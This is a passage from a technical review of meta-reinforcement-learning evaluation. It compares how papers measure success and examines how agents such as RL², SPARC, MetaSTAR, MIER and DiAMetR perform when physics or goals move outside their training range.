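### When to measure success, and in which runs

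Even in identical environments, "success rate" can mean different things. *Hierarchical Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Automated Macro-Action Discovery* (2024) identifies three versions in use: the highest success rate reached at any point in training, success at the last step of an episode, and an average over the episode that is higher when the agent finishes early.

Suppose an episode has 500 steps. One agent closes a drawer after 100 steps and another after 400, and the drawer stays closed in both cases. Both agents score 100% if success is measured at the last step, but they score 80% and 20% if it is averaged over the episode. Both methods are valid, but scores from one can't be compared directly with scores from the other.

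Reporting the highest held-out score reached during training can overstate how well an agent would do on a new task. The agent may improve on the held-out families and then get worse, and a user with a new task has no test scores for choosing when to stop training. In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025), MAML's early gains on the held-out families faded as it specialised in the training families. It finished at 13.2% on the held-out families after 300 training iterations, and reporting its peak would have given a higher score.

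Averaging only the best test results also raises a score, because some of those results are high by chance. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation*, tested a saved copy of their network every 200 epochs over 3,000 epochs, with 20 attempts per task. For each task and seed, they averaged the five best of the 15 results. If every copy truly succeeded half the time, 20 attempts would typically give a result about 11 points away from 50%, and the best five of 15 would average a little over 60%. Their agent's published average on ML10's held-out families is 56.8%. In a separate experiment with one fixed set of weights for each task, they measured 51.1%.

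Scores also depend on how many episodes the agent gets before it is scored. McLean and colleagues allow ten, Najar and colleagues follow the agent through 25, and You and Kurniawati (2025), in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, rank agents by zero-shot test performance, which usually means performance on the first attempt at a task. An agent that explores first will look poor in a zero-shot ranking, even if it later does as well as an agent that succeeds from the start. The agent that succeeds from the start will look good in all three papers, even if it learns nothing from the new task.

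Finally, papers combine their runs differently. McLean and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. If eight runs had success rates of 10, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40, 50 and 80%, their ordinary mean would be 37.5%, their interquartile mean would be 35%, and the best run would score 80%. A single run could give any of the eight values, so MetaBFM's single-run result is less certain than its consistency across five families might suggest.

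### One algorithm, four sets of scores

MAML is a good check on how much all this matters, because several groups have tested it on the same held-out families:

| Test of MAML | ML10 held-out | ML45 held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2019 | 36% | 23.9% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2021 | 31.6% | 39.9% |
| *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, 2025 | 13.2% | not tested |
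| Shang and colleagues, 2026 | 29.3% | 12.5% |

The scores differ by a factor of almost three on ML10 and more than three on ML45. Many papers claim progress based on smaller differences. Training quality probably explains some of the spread. In Shang and colleagues' tests, MAML succeeded in only 7.9% of its attempts at ML45's training families, compared with 40.7% in 2021, so it had little to transfer to the held-out tasks. McLean and colleagues think copying baseline scores from earlier papers has added to the confusion, and they urge researchers to run the baselines themselves.

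The scores also average over only five families, so a single family can change them substantially. Suppose one agent solves one family 90% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time. Its average is (90 + 4 × 10)/5 = 26%. An agent that solves every family 25% of the time ranks below it, despite being better at four of the five.

Something close to this happened with MAML on ML10:

| Held-out family | 2025 test | Shang and colleagues |
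|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 42% | 94% |
| Sweep a block into a hole | 20% | 24.7% |
| Open a drawer | 4% | 22.7% |
| Pull a lever | 0% | 5.3% |
| Place a puck on a shelf | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The averages differ by about 16 points, and more than 10 of those points come from closing the door, an easy task family. MAML had practised opening doors in both cases. The averages alone could mislead readers into thinking that one version of MAML adapts more than twice as well as the other.

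Leaving out a single task family can also reverse a ranking. Shang and colleagues also tested two agents that learn from demonstrations, DP3 and FreqPolicy, which averaged 48.9% and 46.5% on ML10's held-out families. Without the lever task, FreqPolicy would lead DP3 by 53.4% to 49.9%.

### DAMI and learning from demonstrations

Shang and colleagues' agent, DAMI, reached 56.8% on ML10's held-out task families and 37.5% on ML45's. These figures aren't comparable with METTA's or RL²'s because DAMI gets a different kind of help.

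For each held-out task, DAMI receives a written instruction and ten complete demonstrations by a scripted expert, then updates its weights 200 times so that its actions match the expert's. A meta-RL agent starts with no examples of success and must learn from its own attempts which actions earn reward. DAMI doesn't need to explore, so its score measures how well it can imitate a new skill from a few examples.

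Most of DAMI's success on ML10 comes from updating its weights. With no updates, it succeeded in 7.8% of attempts, even though it still received a demonstration and the instruction. Its success rate rose to 23.2% after five updates and 54.7% after 100. The demonstrations also matter, although DAMI reached 45.2% with only one.

Meta-training contributes much less. When Shang and colleagues replaced DAMI's meta-training, a version of MAML, with ordinary imitation of the training tasks, the held-out average on ML10 fell only from 57.9% to 55.5%, a difference smaller than the spread between seeds. Both figures come from a slightly stricter training procedure than the headline result. On ML45, DP3 matched DAMI's 37.5% without meta-training.

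DAMI's results are still informative about meta-RL because they show which task families are hard even with an expert to copy. DAMI closed the door and opened the drawer every time, but it placed the puck on the shelf in only 10.7% of attempts and moved it between bins in 13.7%. Meta-RL agents also score low on these two families, and failure to discover the goal can't be the only reason, since DAMI usually fails on them even after watching ten successful examples.

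## How far does performance fall when the physics leaves the training range?

When only the physics changes, a walking robot still has to walk, but its body is heavier, its motors are weaker or its joints are stiffer than they ever were in training. The drop in success rate ranges from almost nothing to more than half. Outside the training range, a well-trained half-cheetah loses about a third of its success rate and a one-legged robot loses about 60%, while a simulated racing car finishes 99.9% of its laps with engine power and mass it never trained on.

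### Six control problems with an extreme region

Packer and colleagues ran the first controlled study of this kind in 2018. They used six simulated problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill, swinging up a two-link pendulum, holding a single pendulum upright, and walking with the half-cheetah and with the hopper, a robot with one leg. Each problem has two or three adjustable physical parameters and comes in a default version with fixed values, a random version that covers the training range and an extreme version outside it. These are the half-cheetah's values:

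| Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
| Torso density | 1000 | 750–1250 | 500–750 or 1250–1500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

The ranges were chosen by hand so that an agent trained only on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The size of any drop in performance partly reflects that choice.

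The experiments counted successes instead of rewards, because a heavier torso changes how much energy the robot spends, and hence its reward, even if it walks just as far. The half-cheetah and hopper succeed by walking 20 metres. The pendulum succeeds by staying within 60 degrees of vertical for the last 100 of 200 steps.

Two of the agents, A2C and PPO, are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms with no special mechanism for coping with change. A third, EPOpt, trains mainly on the 10% of episodes that went worst. The fourth is RL². EPOpt and RL² both need an underlying algorithm, so Packer and colleagues paired each of them with A2C and with PPO. Every agent trained for 15,000 episodes, which for RL² meant 7,500 trials of two episodes, and they scored RL² on the second episode. These are success rates for the main agents, averaged over the six problems and five runs:

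| Agent | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, feed-forward | 76.6% | 63.7% | 0.83 |
| A2C, recurrent | 72.2% | 60.8% | 0.84 |
| PPO, feed-forward | 70.6% | 48.4% | 0.69 |
| EPOpt with PPO, feed-forward | 85.2% | 59.3% | 0.70 |
| RL² with A2C | 46.3% | 33.5% | 0.72 |
| RL² with PPO | 29.9% | 21.4% | 0.71 |

Interpolation here means training and testing on the random version, so the test environments are new draws from the training distribution. A feed-forward network uses only the current state, so it can't adapt to the environment it is in. It still scored nearly twice as high on extrapolation as the better RL² agent.

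### Why the agent without memory came out ahead

A single cautious gait can work for many bodies. In Packer and colleagues' videos, half-cheetahs trained on varied physics leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps than those trained on the default body. This gait was slower but more stable. A slow robot can still cover the 20 metres needed to pass the test, so an agent can succeed without inferring its own mass.

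The other reason is that RL² often failed to learn at all. When RL² with A2C trained and tested on the default version alone, it succeeded in only 45.8% of attempts, compared with 78.1% for feed-forward A2C. On the hopper it never succeeded in any version. That result tells us nothing about unfamiliar physics, because the agent had no skill to lose. (Plain PPO did learn the hopper, and its success fell from 39.7% to 10.4%.)

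The pendulum is the only problem that RL² with A2C mastered. The agent succeeded in 99.8% of attempts on interpolation and 81.8% on extrapolation, compared with 100% and 79.6% for recurrent A2C and 99.9% and 90.3% for feed-forward A2C. So even when training went well, remembering an earlier episode brought no clear advantage.

Packer and colleagues also varied the number of episodes per trial. More episodes should help an agent that uses its first attempts to learn about the physics, but RL²'s average extrapolation score fell from 55.8% with one episode per trial to 33.5% with two and 28.0% with five. The two-link pendulum was an exception, with interpolation success rising from 20.1% with one episode to 69.9% with five. With one episode per trial, RL² is recurrent A2C with a few extra inputs, such as the previous reward, yet it scored below recurrent A2C on average. Packer and colleagues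 concluded that RL² couldn't use its experience effectively and that longer sequences made it harder to train.

### What the extrapolation score measures

The extrapolation score combines three success rates, each for one pairing of a training version with a test version:

E = (S(default → random) × S(default → extreme) × S(random → extreme))^(1/3)

The score is a geometric mean of three factors, so one very low factor drags it down. Two of the factors come from agents trained on a single fixed task, where RL² can't learn to adapt because nothing varies between trials. Only the last factor measures how an agent trained on varied physics performs on physics outside that range.

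Packer and colleagues don't list that factor separately, but the formula implies that it is at least E³, because no success rate can exceed 100%. For RL² with A2C on the pendulum, the lower limit is 0.818³, or about 55%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. On the half-cheetah, where E was 40.8%, the lower limit is about 7%.

The hill-climbing car results show how much the formula can distort a comparison. RL² with A2C reached the hilltop in time in 57.9% of attempts after training on varied cars, but in only 0.3% after training and testing on the default car. Two of the formula's three factors come from agents trained on the default car, which pulled the extrapolation score down to 21.6%. Feed-forward A2C scored higher on extrapolation (89.7%) than on interpolation (84.1%). Packer and colleagues explain that much of the extreme region pairs a light car with a strong push,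 which makes the hill easier to climb.

Without this problem, the retained share is 0.82 for RL² with A2C and 0.78 for feed-forward A2C, which reverses their order. The study is therefore good evidence that RL² was hard to train in 2018, but it only weakly supports the claim that RL² loses a larger share of its skill when the physics changes.

### Recurrent agents with better training

Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, argued that recurrent agents had a poor reputation because they had been poorly implemented. (A POMDP is a decision process in which the agent can't observe part of the state, such as a robot's mass.) They tested this on several benchmarks, including Packer and colleagues' half-cheetah and hopper.

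Their agent learns with TD3, which reuses stored experience, whereas A2C and PPO learn only from fresh experience. It also uses separate recurrent networks for the policy and the critic. In a simpler problem, an agent with one shared network failed to learn, apparently because the critic's training signal was much stronger than the policy's. On the half-cheetah and hopper, the best version received only the sequence of observations, without past actions or rewards. It has one episode to recognise a heavy body from the body's movement.

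| Robot | Agent | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | RL² with A2C, 2018 | 62.5% | 40.8% | 0.65 |
| Half-cheetah | EPOpt with PPO, 2018 | 99.3% | 53.4% | 0.54 |
| Half-cheetah | Ni and colleagues | 98.9% | 65.6% | 0.66 |
| Hopper | RL² with A2C, 2018 | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Hopper | EPOpt with PPO, 2018 | 80.8% | 21.4% | 0.26 |
| Hopper | Ni and colleagues | 75.7% | 29.9% | 0.39 |

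Ni and colleagues describe extrapolation as training on one range of parameters and testing on a separate one. That matches the random-to-extreme pairing, so their extrapolation scores aren't strictly comparable with the 2018 geometric means, which combine that pairing with others. Their scores are more useful, though, because they show random-to-extreme performance on its own.

With better training, the agent solved the half-cheetah almost completely inside the training range and could learn the hopper. It still scored 33 percentage points lower outside the range on the half-cheetah and 46 points lower on the hopper. RL² showed a similar pattern on ML10 in 2021. Poor training explains the low scores of 2018 but not the remaining gap between scores inside and outside the range.

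Failure to identify the physics may not explain the gap either. Ni and colleagues trained a policy that could see the true parameters. On the hopper, it did about as well outside the training range as the agent that had to infer them. They suspect they hadn't tuned this policy well, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A shorter memory worked better on the hopper. When Ni and colleagues trained the agent on stretches of 5 steps instead of 64, its extrapolation success rose from 29.2% to 41.5%. Five steps may be enough to sense how the body responds to force, and a longer history may make the network more likely to learn patterns that hold only in the training range. Ni and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and a longer memory worked better in other problems.

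### Inference-based agents trained on recorded data

Packer and colleagues tested no agent that infers an explicit task variable. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested six, including a version of PEARL. All of them learned offline, which means that they trained on recorded data and never practised in the simulator. The robots were the hopper and the two-legged walker, with either mass or friction outside the training range. The last column gives the range of retained shares across the five existing agents:

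| Test | PEARL, inside the range | PEARL, outside the range | Retained shares, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass | 524 | 402 | 0.77–0.93 |
| Hopper, friction | 517 | 366 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Walker, mass | 298 | 321 | 0.90–1.26 |
| Walker, friction | 416 | 347 | 0.83–0.94 |

The shares are only rough measures of performance because they are based on returns, and robots of this kind usually earn some reward just for staying upright. Still, no agent's return collapsed. On both robots, the average loss was larger for friction than for mass. That result depends on how far each test went beyond its training range, so it doesn't show that friction is the harder parameter in general.

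The five agents that seemed unaffected by a change in the walker's mass had less skill to lose, averaging a return of only about 310 inside the training range. The sixth, Jeong and colleagues' own PLATO, fell by about a fifth, from 507 inside the range to 401 outside, but still did better on unfamiliar masses than the others did on familiar ones.

### SPARC and the unseen cars

Many later systems make the inference easier by revealing the true physics during training. One is SPARC, which Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues presented in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2026) and tested mainly in Gran Turismo 7, a detailed racing simulator.

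SPARC trains two policies together. The expert policy receives the car's true specifications, such as its mass and wheel size. A context encoder ψ compresses these specifications c into 64 numbers, and the expert learns to drive by reinforcement learning with those numbers as an extra input. The adapter policy never sees the specifications. Its history adapter φ takes the last 50 pairs of observations and actions, h, and learns to produce the same 64 numbers by minimising

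‖φ(h) − ψ(c)‖²

The adapter policy copies the rest of its network from the expert. It also does the driving during training, so the training data include the consequences of its own wrong estimates. After training, only the adapter policy races.

SPARC resembles an inference-based agent such as VariBAD, but its estimate has no measure of uncertainty and its history contains no rewards. It adapts within each episode and carries nothing over to the next.

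The main comparison is with Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), an earlier method that trains the expert first, freezes one version of it and then trains the history adapter to match it. The other baselines are a policy that receives only the current observation, a policy that also receives the history but never learns from the true specifications, and an "oracle" that receives the true specifications even during testing.

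For the first test, Grooten and colleagues ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their specifications were. They trained on the more ordinary 80% and held out the rest, which included a racing kart and a pickup truck. These are the percentages of cars that completed a lap, averaged over three runs:

| Agent | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC, training cars | 99.8% | 95.9% | 100% |
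| SPARC, unseen cars | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| RMA, unseen cars | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| Current observation only, unseen cars | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Observation and history, unseen cars | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| Oracle, unseen cars | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

SPARC lost at most 7 percentage points. Much of that robustness doesn't depend on memory, because a policy with no memory finished with 95% of the unseen cars on Grand Valley and all of them on the short rallycross track. Training on about 400 cars evidently produces a fairly general driving policy. SPARC's inference added about 3 points on Grand Valley and 7 on the long, difficult Nürburgring. A history alone didn't reliably help, since a policy given one without the extra training signal did worse than the memoryless policy on Grand Valley.

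Although the oracle was given exact information about the car it was driving, it finished the track with fewer of the unseen cars than the memoryless policy did on two of the three tracks. Accurate information about an unfamiliar car is of little use to a policy that never learned how to respond to such values.

In March 2025 the game's developers changed its physics in a software update, and Grooten and colleagues ran their old agents on the new version without retraining. On Grand Valley with unseen cars, SPARC's completion rate fell only from 98.1% to 97.1%, while RMA's fell from 95.2% to 81.6% and the memoryless policy's from 93.2% to 74.8%. Inference from recent history mattered much more after the update than in the original test with unseen cars.

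Task inference helped less consistently on simulated robots in wind. Grooten and colleagues trained three robots in a range of wind speeds and tested them in a range twice as wide. Outside the training range, SPARC's average return on the half-cheetah was 10,018, compared with 9,034 for RMA and 5,725 for the memoryless policy. SPARC scored only slightly higher than the memoryless policy on the walker (2,528 against 2,496) and the hopper (1,348 against 1,274). Grigsby and colleagues likewise found only a modest benefit outside the training range when they added task inference to a humanoid controller facing wind and altered gravity.

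### Gradual decline or sudden failure?

To find where performance breaks down, researchers have to change a parameter in steps, because an average over everything outside the training range can't show that point. Grooten and colleagues did this with one racing car. In training, its engine power and mass each varied between 75% and 125% of normal. They then tested a grid of combinations from 50% to 150%.

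SPARC's lap times averaged 0.981 of those of the game's built-in driver inside the training range and 0.991 outside it, a slowdown of about 1%. RMA's average went from 0.981 to 1.000. Of the grid's 441 combinations, 320 lie outside the training range, and three runs of each make 960 tests. The published percentages correspond to 1 failure to finish for SPARC, 8 for RMA, 12 for the memoryless policy and 16 for the policy with a plain history.

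The failures occur mostly when the car is very light and its engine very powerful. Heavy cars with weak engines are equally far from the training range, but they are only slow. A parameter's distance from its training range is therefore a poor predictor of how much performance falls.

The ratio of power to mass may be a better measure of how far a car is from the training range. In training, this ratio ran from 0.6 (75/125) to about 1.7 (125/75) times its normal value. A car with 150% power and 50% mass has three times the normal ratio, far above the training range. A car with 150% of both has a normal ratio, even though both parameters are out of range. Packer and colleagues' extreme region would include both cars and average their results. It would also leave out cars with just one unusual parameter, which make up 220 of the 320 combinations in the racing test.

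The choice of score also affects whether a decline looks gradual or sudden. Suppose a hopper covers 26 metres at normal mass and 2 metres less for each 10% of extra mass. Its distance declines steadily, but its success rate at walking 20 metres stays at 100% until the extra mass passes 30%, then drops to zero. Real robots can also fail abruptly, because a robot that falls or a car that leaves the track may not recover.

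On the Nürburgring, SPARC failed to finish more often with unseen cars than with training cars, and its finished laps were slower relative to the built-in driver's. Grooten and colleagues count an unfinished lap as twice the built-in driver's time. By that measure, the average ratio of SPARC's lap time to the built-in driver's rose from 1.025 with training cars to 1.120 with unseen ones. Among cars that finished, the ratio rose only from about 0.98 to 1.01. Most of the decline thus comes from cars that didn't finish, although those that did were probably easier to drive.

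A change beyond the training range can even improve performance. The walker earned its highest returns in tailwinds, and the hill-climbing car did better with a stronger engine. Averaging returns across headwinds and tailwinds can therefore hide a serious failure in one direction, because gains in the other offset it.

Studies also differ in how far their tests go beyond the training range. Packer and colleagues' half-cheetah tests and the racing grid both double the width of the training range. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues, 2026) widens the hopper's mass range by only a third, measured on a logarithmic scale. Two agents that retain the same share of their performance may therefore have faced quite different changes.

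A sweep can also fail to measure how well agents handle changed physics. *GEM* (2026) tests agents that learn from recorded data and don't adapt, scaling the robots' body mass in steps. On the tasks where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, every method scored close to zero, including simple imitation of the recorded actions. The paper treats this as a fault in the test and draws no conclusion about the agents.

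## How far does performance fall when goals or rewards leave the training range?

An unfamiliar goal changes which behaviour earns reward, but the robot's body stays the same and the movement it needs is often close to one it has learned. The loss in performance ranges from none to almost total. On one test of a four-legged robot running in unfamiliar directions, the best agent kept 22% of its return and four others kept almost none, while another agent kept all of its return on a very similar test. A conventional meta-RL agent fails to respond when a new reward calls for behaviour that training never rewarded, such as crouching instead of walking.

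### Goals just outside the range

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*, ran four tests in which every new goal lies close to the training range:

| Test | Training goals | Test goals |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah speed, with ordinary or sparse rewards | 0.5 to 2.5 m/s | 0 to 0.5 and 2.5 to 3 m/s |
| Ant direction | 45° to 315° | less than 45° either side of 0° |
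| Point robot position, sparse rewards | 22.5° to 157.5° on a half-circle | the two ends of the half-circle |

The ant is a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for its speed in the target direction. The point robot has to find a hidden spot on a half-circle of radius 1. A sparse reward is zero until the robot is close to its goal, which here means within 0.5 m/s of the target speed or 0.2 units of the target position.

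All five agents learned offline from recordings, and all infer a task variable. FOCAL, CORRO, CSRO and UNICORN are earlier designs. The fifth, Qian and colleagues' MetaSTAR, trains a transformer to predict the next state and reward in compressed form, and derives its task belief from the transformer's summary of recent experience. This should make the belief depend more on how the task works and less on the behaviour of the policy that made the recordings. MetaSTAR also trains its policy on predicted experience and lowers the critic's estimates for actions that the recordings don't cover.

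Each agent gathered its own experience of the new task. These are the returns in the final episode, inside and then outside the training range:

| Agent | Speed | Speed, sparse | Direction | Position, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | −164 → −115 | 190 → 119 | 75 → 0 | 5 → 7 |
| CORRO | −76 → −214 | 214 → 18 | 136 → −40 | 17 → 10 |
| CSRO | −223 → −287 | 183 → 96 | 143 → −7 | 2 → 8 |
| UNICORN | −68 → −110 | 240 → 135 | 200 → about 0 | 4 → 6 |
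| MetaSTAR | −53 → −107 | 269 → 142 | 269 → 59 | 36 → 7 |

In the ordinary speed test, the robot loses one point per step for each m/s of error, plus a little for large actions. An episode has 200 steps, so MetaSTAR's average error was at most 0.27 m/s inside the training range and 0.54 m/s outside. The test speeds lie up to 0.5 m/s beyond the range, so a robot that always ran at the nearest training speed would add about 0.25 m/s to its error. MetaSTAR's error therefore rose about as much as one would expect if it ran only at speeds it had trained on. CORRO's error rose from at most 0.38 m/s to about 1.07 m/s, so it must often have run at a speed far from even the training speed nearest the target. FOCAL did better outside the range than inside, mainly because it did so badly inside.

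The direction test is stronger evidence for a similar point. No test direction is more than 45° from a training direction, so an ant that ran in the nearest training direction would keep about 90% of its reward on average. MetaSTAR kept 22%, and CORRO ran the wrong way on balance. These agents already had gaits that would have worked well, but they didn't select them.

Agents fail partly because they gather poor evidence, which can happen on familiar goals too. An agent that rarely finds the reward has little information from which to infer its location. On the point robot, with training and test goals both drawn from the full half-circle, UNICORN's return was 40 when it could infer the goal from recordings of the task and 6 when it had to explore for itself. MetaSTAR's return fell from 42 to 21 in the same comparison.

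### The same missing quarter with a different result

*Meta-DT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also trained the ant on three quarters of the circle, from 0 to 1.5π radians (0° to 270°), and tested it on the remaining quarter. The paper's agent, also called Meta-DT, scored 412.7 on that quarter and 412.0 in the usual test, where training and test directions both come from the whole circle. Its retained share is therefore 1.00. The four other agents scored between 142 and 282 on the remaining quarter, compared with 247 to 287 in the usual test.

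Meta-DT has an encoder that turns the last four steps into a task variable z. The encoder trains together with two predictors, R for the reward and T for the next state, by minimising

(r − R(s, a; z))² + (s′ − T(s, a; z))²

After this training, the encoder stays fixed. A transformer then takes z, the current state, the return the agent should still aim for, and a five-step excerpt from the agent's earlier episodes in the task, and outputs an action. Meta-DT picks the excerpt where its predictions were worst, on the theory that those steps contain what z has missed. Wang and colleagues attribute the result on the missing quarter to the predictive model. The ant's mechanics are the same in every direction, so what the model learned in three quarters of the circle should mostly hold in the fourth.

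The explanation is plausible, but the test was probably also easier than Qian and colleagues'. CORRO and CSRO, which were tested in both studies, ended with negative returns in Qian and colleagues' direction test, whereas no agent scored below 142 in Wang and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues gave each agent a fixed number of trajectories to work out the task before they scored it. When they removed these trajectories in their usual tests, Meta-DT lost about 5% of its performance on average, and most of the other agents lost about 20–35%. They didn't repeat this comparison on the missing quarter.

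The recordings also limited how high the agent could score, because they came from half-trained policies that earned between a third and a half of an expert's return. When 30% of the recordings came from experts, Meta-DT scored 908 in the usual test. A score of 412 is easier to match in a new direction than one of 908, so the retained share might fall below 1.00 with better training.

### A wider gap, and joints that work backwards

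Nothing corrects PEARL's encoder if it misreads an unfamiliar task. Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, replaced the encoder with gradient descent. Their agent, MIER, learns a model p̂ that predicts the next state and reward from the current state, the action and a short context vector c. On a new task it collects one or two episodes and adjusts c to make them more probable:

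c ← c − η · ∇ E[ −log p̂(s′, r | s, a; c) ]

The gradient is with respect to c, and η is the step size. MIER can repeat this step until its predictions fit, even on a task unlike any in training. Its policy receives c as an input, much as PEARL's receives z.

The policy can behave badly even with a correct context vector, because it may never have been trained on a similar one. MIER therefore adds a second stage, called experience relabelling. It takes states stored from the training tasks, chooses an action in each, and uses the adapted model to predict the reward and next state in the new task. The policy then continues training on this synthetic experience. Because this changes the policy's weights, MIER is a gradient-based learner, and its results are mainly useful here for comparison with PEARL.

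Mendonca and colleagues used three kinds of test:

- **Speed.** The half-cheetah always has to run at 2.5 to 3 m/s in the test. In the medium version it trains at 0 to 2.5 m/s, and in the hard version at 0 to 1.5 m/s, which leaves a gap of at least 1 m/s.
- **Direction.** The ant trains on three quarters of the circle and is tested on the rest, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment.
- **Reversed joints.** Some joints respond to commands in the opposite direction. In training, three of the half-cheetah's first five joints work backwards. In the test, the sixth joint always does, along with two of the others.

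The reversed-joint tests change the dynamics but not the reward. Training and test tasks reverse the same number of joints and differ only in which joints those are. The half-cheetah has ten possible combinations in training and ten others in the test. The ant has four of its first seven joints reversed in training, and its eighth joint plus three others reversed in the test.

MIER beat PEARL and MAML in the hard speed test and, by a large margin, in the direction test. In the medium speed test it only matched MQL, an earlier agent that also reuses data from training tasks. MIER's second stage improved its results on both speed tests. But even without that stage, MIER did consistently better than PEARL as the test speeds and directions moved away from training, so PEARL's task belief seems to cause at least part of its poor performance.

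The results with reversed joints were less uniform. On the half-cheetah, adjusting the context vector alone clearly beat PEARL. On the ant, this did about as well as PEARL, and MIER came out ahead only with relabelling. In all these tests, MIER's lead over MAML is harder to interpret, because every agent trained on the same amount of experience and MAML needs far more than the others to learn well.

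All the agents, including MIER, performed worse the further the task was from the training range. In the speed test, returns fell as the target speed rose above 1.5 m/s. In the direction test, returns were lowest near the middle of the quarter of directions missing from training, where the nearest training direction is 45° away.

### The slope for RL² and VariBAD

*Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta et al., 2022) reports the same kind of decline for RL², VariBAD and HyperX, a VariBAD variant that gets extra reward for exploring during training. In three of the paper's four environments, an ant, a gripper or a pushed block must reach a hidden target. In the fourth, a simple robot must navigate in wind, so the dynamics vary instead of the reward.

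If training covers targets at distances from 0 to p₁, the first test outside that range covers only distances from p₁ to p₂, the next only p₂ to p₃, and so on.

All the agents' returns declined as the bands moved outwards, but those of DiAMetR, Ajay and colleagues' own agent, declined much more slowly, so its lead grew. Ajay and colleagues had fine-tuned RL², VariBAD and HyperX on 250 trials from each test distribution, to match the 250 trials DiAMetR uses to adjust to it. These three agents' returns therefore fell despite extra training on the test tasks, and the results don't show how steeply they would fall with frozen weights.

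DiAMetR slows the decline by training several policies, each for a different amount of change. It first learns a model of the training tasks in which a hidden variable z, with a standard normal distribution p(z), determines the rewards or dynamics. An adversary then looks for another distribution q(z) on which the current policy does badly, subject to

KL( p(z) ‖ q(z) ) ≤ ε

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two distributions differ. A larger ε allows tasks less like the training tasks. In a new environment, DiAMetR tries its policies over the 250 trials and increasingly favours the one that earns the most reward. The policy for the largest ε did worse than the others when the test tasks were close to the training tasks. Lee and Chung's LDM and a later agent called TAVT also train on invented tasks and face test goals disjoint from their training goals.

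Ajay and colleagues explain both the steep decline and this price with a simplified search problem. An agent has to find a hidden goal g, and each exploratory episode ends at some location. If it ends at g with probability d(g), the agent needs 1/d(g) episodes on average to find the goal. Training picks the probabilities that minimise the average search time over the training goals:

minimise Σ p(g)/d(g), subject to Σ d(g) = 1

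The solution makes d(g) proportional to √p(g). A goal with no chance of appearing in training therefore gets no visits at all.

Suppose there are 100 locations and training goals appear in only 10 of them. An agent using the best strategy searches those 10 equally often and needs 10 episodes on average to find the goal, but it never finds a goal anywhere else. If 1% of training goals came from the other 90 locations, the best strategy would take about 13 episodes to find a goal in the usual places and about 390 to find one elsewhere. A little variety in training therefore lets the agent find goals in the other locations, though slowly, and adds only about three episodes to ordinary tasks. The example assumes that the agent learns nothing until it reaches the goal. If rewards rose gradually as it approached, it could in principle do much better.

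### Estimating the reward separately

In many of these tests, agents fail to follow the reward even though it rises gradually. MetaBFM, the agent that failed on ML45, addresses this by keeping a conventional meta-RL policy and adding a separate way to estimate the reward function.

The addition comes from behaviour foundation models, which learn to maximise many possible rewards without receiving any during training. They describe each state s by a list of learned features φ(s), and assume that any reward is a weighted sum of those features:

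r(s) ≈ φ(s) · w

The model learns a policy for each of many weight vectors w. It also learns to predict ψ, the discounted total of the features that the policy will collect. The dot product of ψ and w gives the expected return, so one network can evaluate behaviour under any reward that is a weighted sum of these features.

On a new task, the agent only has to find w, which it does by linear regression on the states and rewards it has experienced. Suppose the features are a robot's forward speed and the height of its torso. The robot earns a reward of −1.0 at a speed of 1.0 and a height of 1.2, and −0.5 at a speed of 0.5 and the same height. The only weights that fit are −1 for speed and 0 for height. The agent then uses its policy for those weights, which makes the robot run backwards, even if no training task rewarded that.

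With few observations, many weight vectors w fit the data, so MetaBFM keeps a probability distribution over w and acts on a new sample from it at every step. PEARL also acts on samples from a belief distribution, but its encoder learned the range of possible tasks from the training tasks, whereas MetaBFM's regression initially treats all directions of w alike.

To combine this with ordinary meta-RL, Grigsby and colleagues added a second critic, Q_R, and trained the policy to maximise

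(1 − α) · ψ·w + α · Q_R

Q_R learns from (1 − β) times a curiosity reward plus β times the training task's real reward. The curiosity reward favours states that are new within the current trial and observations that help the agent identify the dynamics. During training, α and β vary at random and the policy receives their values as inputs. At test time, the user can set them to get three kinds of behaviour from the same network:

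| α | β | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Follows rewards as a conventional meta-RL agent does |
| 0 | 0 | Estimates w and acts on the estimate |
| 1 | 0 | Explores |

The agent also has to handle changing dynamics, which behaviour foundation models normally can't do. A separate transformer therefore summarises the dynamics for the policy, using recent states and actions. It is trained to predict the action that led from one state to the next and the features of the next state.

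### Why a conventional agent ignores an unfamiliar reward

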